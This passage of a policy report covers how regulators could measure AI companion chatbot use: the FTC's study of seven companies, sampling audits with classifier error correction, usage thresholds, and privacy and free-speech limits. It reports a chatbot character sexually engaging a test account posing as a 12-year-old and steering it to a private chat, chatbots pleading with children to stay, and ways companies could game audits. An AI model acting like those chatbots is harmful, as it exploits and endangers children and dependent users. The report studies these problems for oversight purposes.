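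American legislators are considering repeated assessment too. Whitford (2026) reports that a bill from two Democrats in the House of Representatives would require chatbot developers to assess regularly whether their products foster emotional dependence. JCOTS's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, recommends reviewing the effects of chatbot laws after they pass. Both ideas would suit the KIDS Act, because nobody yet knows whether removing memory and affectionate greetings makes children less dependent or only sends them to another chatbot. Legislators could ban the behaviours that testers can identify quickly, such as pleading with a child to stay, and leave room to tighten or relax the rules on warmth and memory as longer studies produce results.

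## How a regulator can find out what a product is used for

Anyone studying how an app's greeting affects its young users, or how many people confide in the app, needs records that usually only the company has. The FTC has demanded many such records from seven companies.

### The FTC's study of seven companies

In September 2025 the FTC's commissioners voted 3–0 to order Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. The FTC used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows broad studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose, so it didn't need to suspect the companies of breaking the law. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC can go to federal court if a company refuses to answer, and a company can petition the FTC to narrow or cancel its order. The FTC doesn't use the answers for law enforcement, but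 they can influence whom it investigates later.

A company that received the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) had to answer it even if the company called its product entertainment. The order defines an AI companion product as any generative AI program that can simulate humanlike communication, for example by offering emotional support, advice or entertainment. This definition covers both ChatGPT and Character.AI. An official of each company had to swear to the answers, most of which had to cover the period since January 2022.

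Several of the FTC's demands bear directly on actual use:

- **Revenue:** each product's monthly revenue by source and by users' age group, and any link the company had found between revenue and engagement.
- **Time:** the minutes that users spend per day and per month, at the median and the 75th and 95th percentiles.
- **Characters:** the 100 most popular each year, ranked by number of users, by how often people chat with them and by how long.
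- **Sexual content:** how common sexual replies are in each age group, and how the company decided what to allow.
- **Testing:** research on harm or engagement, including A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users.
- **Age limits:** the age checks that the company used or considered, and its reasons for rejecting any.
- **Claims:** what the company told users about the product's uses, and what it told app stores about the right age for it.

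Estimates of how long people spend on Character.AI differ twentyfold. The percentiles could resolve this disagreement, and would show how much time the heaviest users spend there. The FTC could also compare what a company told app stores with the characters its teenage users chose.

The FTC asked companies how they categorise users' behaviour. It did not ask directly how many people use each product for friendship, romance, stories or advice, but the answers should include those figures where they exist. A company that has never sorted its conversations this way may have nothing to report.

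The study also reveals little about older people, because the FTC put everyone aged 25 or over into one group. The Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026) asked the FTC to study older people separately, citing a 76-year-old man who was fatally injured while travelling to meet a chatbot he believed was a real person. Senators Schiff and Padilla (2025) wanted data on heavy users, especially teenagers, whom a company's systems had flagged for self-harm and who then abruptly stopped using the service. Some of those users may have died, while others may have recovered or deleted the app. A total wouldn't show how many fall into each group, and finding out what happened to each user would require identifying them.

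#### When the report will appear

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) in June that the FTC was already receiving data and that he expected to publish the report sometime in 2027. It had not been published by early December 2026. Ferguson said such studies usually take about five years, and that he had chosen only a few companies so that the report wouldn't be out of date when it appeared. The industry has nonetheless changed, as Character.AI has barred under-18s from open-ended chat and gone bankrupt.

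Ferguson also said the answers would help the FTC understand what consumers expect of chatbots, and so judge whether the companies' claims are false. Outsiders may not be able to make the same comparison, because the FTC's secretary, Tabor (2025), told the companies in a covering letter that the agency would report confidential commercial information only in aggregate or anonymously. Character Technologies is the only one of the seven whose main business is companion characters, so combined totals could hide its figures among those of much larger companies. The study does not include Luka, Chai or the small romance sites.

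The chatbot study is separate from the FTC's investigation into possible violations of consumer-protection law by Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The agency opened that investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. In October, as part of that investigation, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Anthropic did not receive an order in the chatbot study.

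### Comparing the tools

A compulsory notice is one of six main ways to learn how people use a companion product.

| Tool | What it shows | What it misses | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory notice | Records that only the company has | Anything the company never recorded | Choose convenient definitions, or keep fewer records |
| Test accounts | How the product responds in a chosen situation | How often real users are in that situation | Recognise the testers, or fix only the replies they check |
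| Donated chats | What volunteers and their chatbots write | People who decline, and chats that donors hold back | Make chats hard to export |
| Revenue by feature | Which uses bring in money | Free users, and features that serve several uses | Sell everything in one bundle |
| Internal experiments | What the company knew when it chose a design | Any effect it did not measure | Stop testing, or measure only engagement |
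| Automated classification | How common each use is | What users meant, and whether it did them good | Choose software that overlooks awkward cases |

Swearing to an answer makes lying riskier, but a company can still mislead with a definition. If it classifies romantic role-play as fiction, it can truthfully swear that few of its conversations are romantic. The FTC let each company define "chat session" and asked only that it explain its definition, so the companies' session counts may not be comparable. A regulator should write the important definitions itself. It should also use test accounts to check some answers, such as Chai's on self-harm in Australia.

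Test accounts are best for finding breaches of a rule, because one conversation can be enough to prove that a safeguard failed. In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa describes a sexual exchange between a Character.AI character, supposedly aged 21, and a researcher posing as a 12-year-old, which the character tried to move to a "private" chat.

One advantage of donated chats is that the company doesn't choose them. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for differences between donors and other users with a Heckman selection model, which estimates who is likely to donate and adjusts the results. The adjustment relies on assumptions about the people who declined, which nobody can fully check without seeing their chats. Regulators could at least make donation easier by requiring companies to offer an export button.

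Revenue by feature is least useful for products with a single subscription. For these products, the regulator could ask what people were doing just before they paid. If most new subscribers had just reached a paywall in a romantic scene, the company would struggle to argue that they were paying for a wellness app.

A company's internal experiments may be the best evidence of its intent. The FTC's definition of research covers both the company's own A/B tests and outside studies it has read. Character Technologies would therefore have to produce the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues if it knew of their findings and had a copy. However, as with Character.AI's risk scores, treating every experiment as an admission would discourage companies from running them, unless the law also held companies responsible for obvious risks they ignored.

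#### Sorting conversations without reading them

Only automated classification can directly estimate how common a use is among all of a product's conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes Anthropic's system, which uses language models to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and to group similar ones. The system discards groups that are too small and releases a short description of each remaining group. Anthropic used this approach for its figures on emotional conversations with Claude.

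Classification works better alongside a survey, because a transcript doesn't show what the user wanted. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, linked an automated analysis of users' conversations to the same users' answers to a short survey about whether they saw ChatGPT more as a tool or a companion. A regulator could use that method to check whether people whose chats look romantic see them that way. An independent survey would provide a further check. The GAO reports that a fifth of young Americans say they ask chatbots for mental health advice. If the companies' combined totals suggested 2%, the difference would need to be investigated.

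### Auditing a sample of conversations

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of an app's conversations are companionship and expects it to be about 5%. An auditor draws conversations at random from the whole period, so that the company can't choose them. To estimate the share to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, the auditor needs about

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² = 1,825 conversations.

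The 1.96 comes from the 95% confidence level, and the 0.01 is the one-point margin of error. The size of the app hardly matters, since a sample of 1,825 conversations is about as informative for an app with a billion conversations as for one with a million.

That calculation assumes the auditor sorts every conversation correctly. Suppose instead the auditor uses software that catches 90% of companionship conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 91 of the 1,825 conversations are really companionship, and the software catches 82 of them. It also flags 87 of the remaining 1,734, for a total of 169, or 9.25%, so companionship seems almost twice as common as it is.

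The auditor can correct the result with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI classifiers:

true share = (measured share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Here the formula gives a real companionship share of (9.25% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 4.25 ÷ 85 = 5%. The measured share would be 5% even if there were no companionship use, and it rises by 0.85 percentage points for every percentage point of real companionship use. Subtracting the 5% and dividing by 0.85 therefore recovers the real share.

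#### What the correction costs

Dividing by 0.85 also magnifies the random error. With 1,825 conversations, the margin is about 1.6 points instead of one, and the auditor would need almost 4,500 conversations to bring it back to one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when the software classifies poorly, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction can also produce a negative share. If the software flagged only 4% of conversations, the corrected figure would be −1.2%, and the auditor should report that the use is too rare for this software to measure.

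The auditor also has to know the software's error rates. If the software flags 6% of ordinary conversations and the auditor assumes 5%, the corrected result will be 6.1% when the true figure is 5%. To estimate the false-positive rate to within one point, people would have to read about 1,825 ordinary conversations, as many as in the original sample. Even then, the errors from the original sample and the false-positive estimate would together leave a margin of about two points.

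False alarms matter even more for rarer uses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily audit by Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, that estimates what share of users' views go to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1%, and software wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, about half of its flags will be wrong. Pinterest samples risky posts more heavily to find enough rare cases, then reweights the results to avoid overstating how common they are. It also keeps checking the software against human judgments.

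Dobi and colleagues found that these estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is another reason not to rely on complaints. Pinterest's experience suggests that regular audits are practical, although Pinterest posts are much less private than conversations with a companion. The company keeps the actual percentages for sensitive categories confidential, so a regulator would probably need legal power to obtain such figures.

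A company that wanted a low figure could choose software that misses most companionship use. If the software caught only 20% of cases and had no false positives, a true rate of 5% would appear as 1%. The formula would recover the true rate only if the auditor knew that the software caught 20% of cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which tested an AI judge of customer-service-style agents, concludes that when software flags nothing, the result puts no limit on the true rate without separate human checks. The auditor should therefore choose or test the software independently of the company.

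#### From conversations to people

The 5% is a share of conversations, and a few heavy users could account for most of it. To estimate the share of users, the auditor has to sample users and look at, say, a month of each one's conversations.

Counting anyone with at least one flagged conversation as a companion user makes false alarms worse. If someone has 20 ordinary conversations in a month and the software wrongly flags 5% of such conversations, there is a 64% chance that it will flag at least one. Requiring at least four flagged conversations reduces the chance of wrongly counting that person to under 2%, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because software that mistakes one chapter of a fantasy novel for a romance will probably make the same mistake with the next. The stricter definition also misses people who confide in a chatbot only once or twice a month, sometimes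 about something serious.

### When measured use should trigger duties

Rules on crisis support and honest design should apply to every chatbot, so a regulator doesn't need to measure companion use before enforcing them. Heavier duties could begin once companion use passes a set share of a product's users or a set number of people. These might include independent audits, long-term studies of dependence, and notice before a company withdraws a model that people have grown attached to.

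Suppose the thresholds are 10% of monthly users or 500,000 people in the regulator's country.

| Invented product | Monthly users | Companion users | Do the duties begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girlfriend site | 400 | 380 (95%) | Yes, because of the share |
| Storytelling app, first year | 300,000 | 24,000 (8%) | No |
| Storytelling app, second year | 300,000 | 36,000 (12%) | Yes, because of the share |
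| General assistant | 200 million | 2 million (1%) | Yes, because of the number |
| Bank's chatbot | 5 million | 5,000 (0.1%) | No |

A rule based only on the share of companion users would miss the assistant, which has far more of them than all the others combined, while a rule based only on their number would miss the girlfriend site. Using both measures also prevents a company from escaping the rule by adding a popular homework helper, which would lower the share of companion users but not their number.

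#### Small sites

An audit makes little sense for the girlfriend site, because its advertisements already show what it is for and a sample of 1,825 conversations could include several from every user. The law could presume that a product sold as a companion passes the share threshold. It is harder to decide what to require of a developer like Seewa AI's, whose site earned about $100 a month. Such a developer could not afford a long-term study, but a total exemption would miss some of the most disturbing characters, which appeared on small sites. A short list of design rules that a regulator could check with test accounts would be more realistic.

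#### Large assistants

For the assistant, 500,000 people would be only 0.25% of users. Estimating that share to within 0.05 percentage points would require a sample of about 38,000 users, even if the software made no errors. With imperfect software, false alarms could easily outnumber real cases. The number threshold is therefore hardest to measure for the products where it matters most. A company that publishes its own estimates of emotional use could accept the duties without an audit, and a large independent survey might be enough for other companies.

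As with age checks, the duties should apply only to the companion use, and not to the other 198 million people.

#### Drift

The storytelling app crossed the threshold between the first year and the second, so a single audit at launch would have missed the change. If the margin of error is two points, 8% and 12% are only just distinguishable from 10%, and an app near the threshold could fall on either side of it each year by chance. To keep duties from starting and stopping by chance, the regulator could impose them after two results in a row above 10% and lift them only after two in a row below, say, 7%. The auditor should also run any new classifier on the previous year's sample, because a new classifier can change the result even when people use the app as they did before.

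#### Companies that avoid measuring

A company that doesn't measure companion use can't discover that it has passed a threshold, which gives it a reason not to measure. The law could remove this incentive by treating such a company as though it had passed the threshold, as New York's 2026 law treats people of unknown age as children. Regulators would also have to count products with the same owner together, or a company could stay under the threshold by splitting one app into several.

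The presumption would be unfair to a company that can't read its users' conversations because it encrypts them or deletes them quickly. Such a company protects its users' privacy better than most. It should be able to rely on an independent survey of its users instead, even though the result would be less precise.

Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The storytelling app might make its characters colder to lonely users or remove the ones that people confide in. That could reduce dependence or send those users to the girlfriend site. Publishing the figure for every large product, even those below the threshold, would weaken this incentive a little.

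### Privacy, cost and free speech

#### Intimate chats

An audit of companion use has to examine some of the most private things people write. It could also create a new private record by labeling each account as used for sex or companionship. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale shows how records that a company made for one purpose can pass to a new owner.

Several safeguards would reduce this risk. The company can run the software on its own systems and give the regulator only totals. It can delete the labels as soon as it has counted them, and the law can ban their use for advertising or for action against a user. The FTC took some similar precautions when it asked companies to remove identifying details from the complaints they handed over and to contact its staff before sending anyone's sensitive health information.

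Releasing only summaries does not guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Anthropic's system that contained invented medical chats. An attacker who already knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history from up to 65% of the targeted chats. When the attack appeared to succeed, the result was almost never wrong. Automated privacy checks missed major leaks.

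Anthropic questioned how practical such an attack would be. In August 2026 it presented a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through the system, and reported that independent testers had failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the testers did not consider an attacker who was involved in the research or knew someone who was. Both can be right, because the two groups assumed different attackers.

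A regulator can avoid much of this problem by asking only for counts in categories chosen in advance. An audit of companion use needs nothing more, and the leaks came through written summaries. The auditor could also use differential privacy, which adds a small amount of random noise so that no single person's data noticeably affect the result. Changing the count by four conversations out of 1,825 would move the share by only 0.2 percentage points, far less than the sampling error. Results broken down by age and region would need more protection because the groups would be smaller.

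People still have to read some conversations to measure the software's error rates. The auditor could ask users for permission, but those who agree may write differently from those who refuse. Staged conversations would protect everyone's privacy, but software that works on them may fail on real ones. Nobody has yet found a way to check the software on a representative sample without reading chats that some users would have wanted to keep private.

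#### Lawful adult use

Some adults will object even if no person reads their chats. Someone who knows that software is scanning chats for sexual role-play on a regulator's behalf may stop writing it, although it is legal. Letting users opt out would address that objection but make the audit somewhat less accurate. Suppose a fifth of users opt out, and 10% of them use the app for companionship, against 5% of the rest. The audit will show 5% when the true figure is 6%. That error is tolerable, but if most companion users opted out, the audit would be nearly worthless. Auditors should therefore publish the opt-out rate beside the result.

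Even if users can opt out, it is still an open question whether the state should measure adults' private fiction at all. The case for measuring it is much stronger when there is evidence of harm, such as signs of dependence, than when a regulator is merely curious about how much of an app's use is sexual.

#### Cost

Classification has become much cheaper. At Pinterest, language models cut the cost of labelling by more than 90% and made it about 15 times faster than human review alone. But people still have to check the software. If a long companion chat takes ten minutes to read, 1,825 chats take about 300 hours, and using three human judges, as Pinterest does, would triple that. The expense would be small for OpenAI but a serious burden for Nomi, which has seven employees.

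Inconsistent rules would add to the cost. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-policy think tank, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns of a patchwork of rules that makes compliance harder without protecting children. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans but supports transparency and targeted safeguards. Publishing usage figures fits that position fairly well, especially if the states agree on one definition of companion use so that a company needs only one audit.

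#### Free speech

In the United States, a company could argue that a duty to report what its users talk about forces it to speak, and that a duty triggered by romantic conversations singles out speech because of its subject. The second argument seems stronger, because a storytelling app would face new obligations if its users preferred love stories to detective stories, even if neither kind of story harmed them.

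Regulators could reduce the risk if they defined companion use by the user's relationship with a character instead of the subject of the conversation. For example, they could count people who return to the same character and describe it as a friend or partner. They could also limit the resulting duties to safety and research, and not restrict lawful stories. But someone would still have to interpret what users say, and a novelist may return to the same character every night for a year. It is unclear whether software can reliably tell that novelist from someone who is in love with the character, or whether American courts would accept such a rule.
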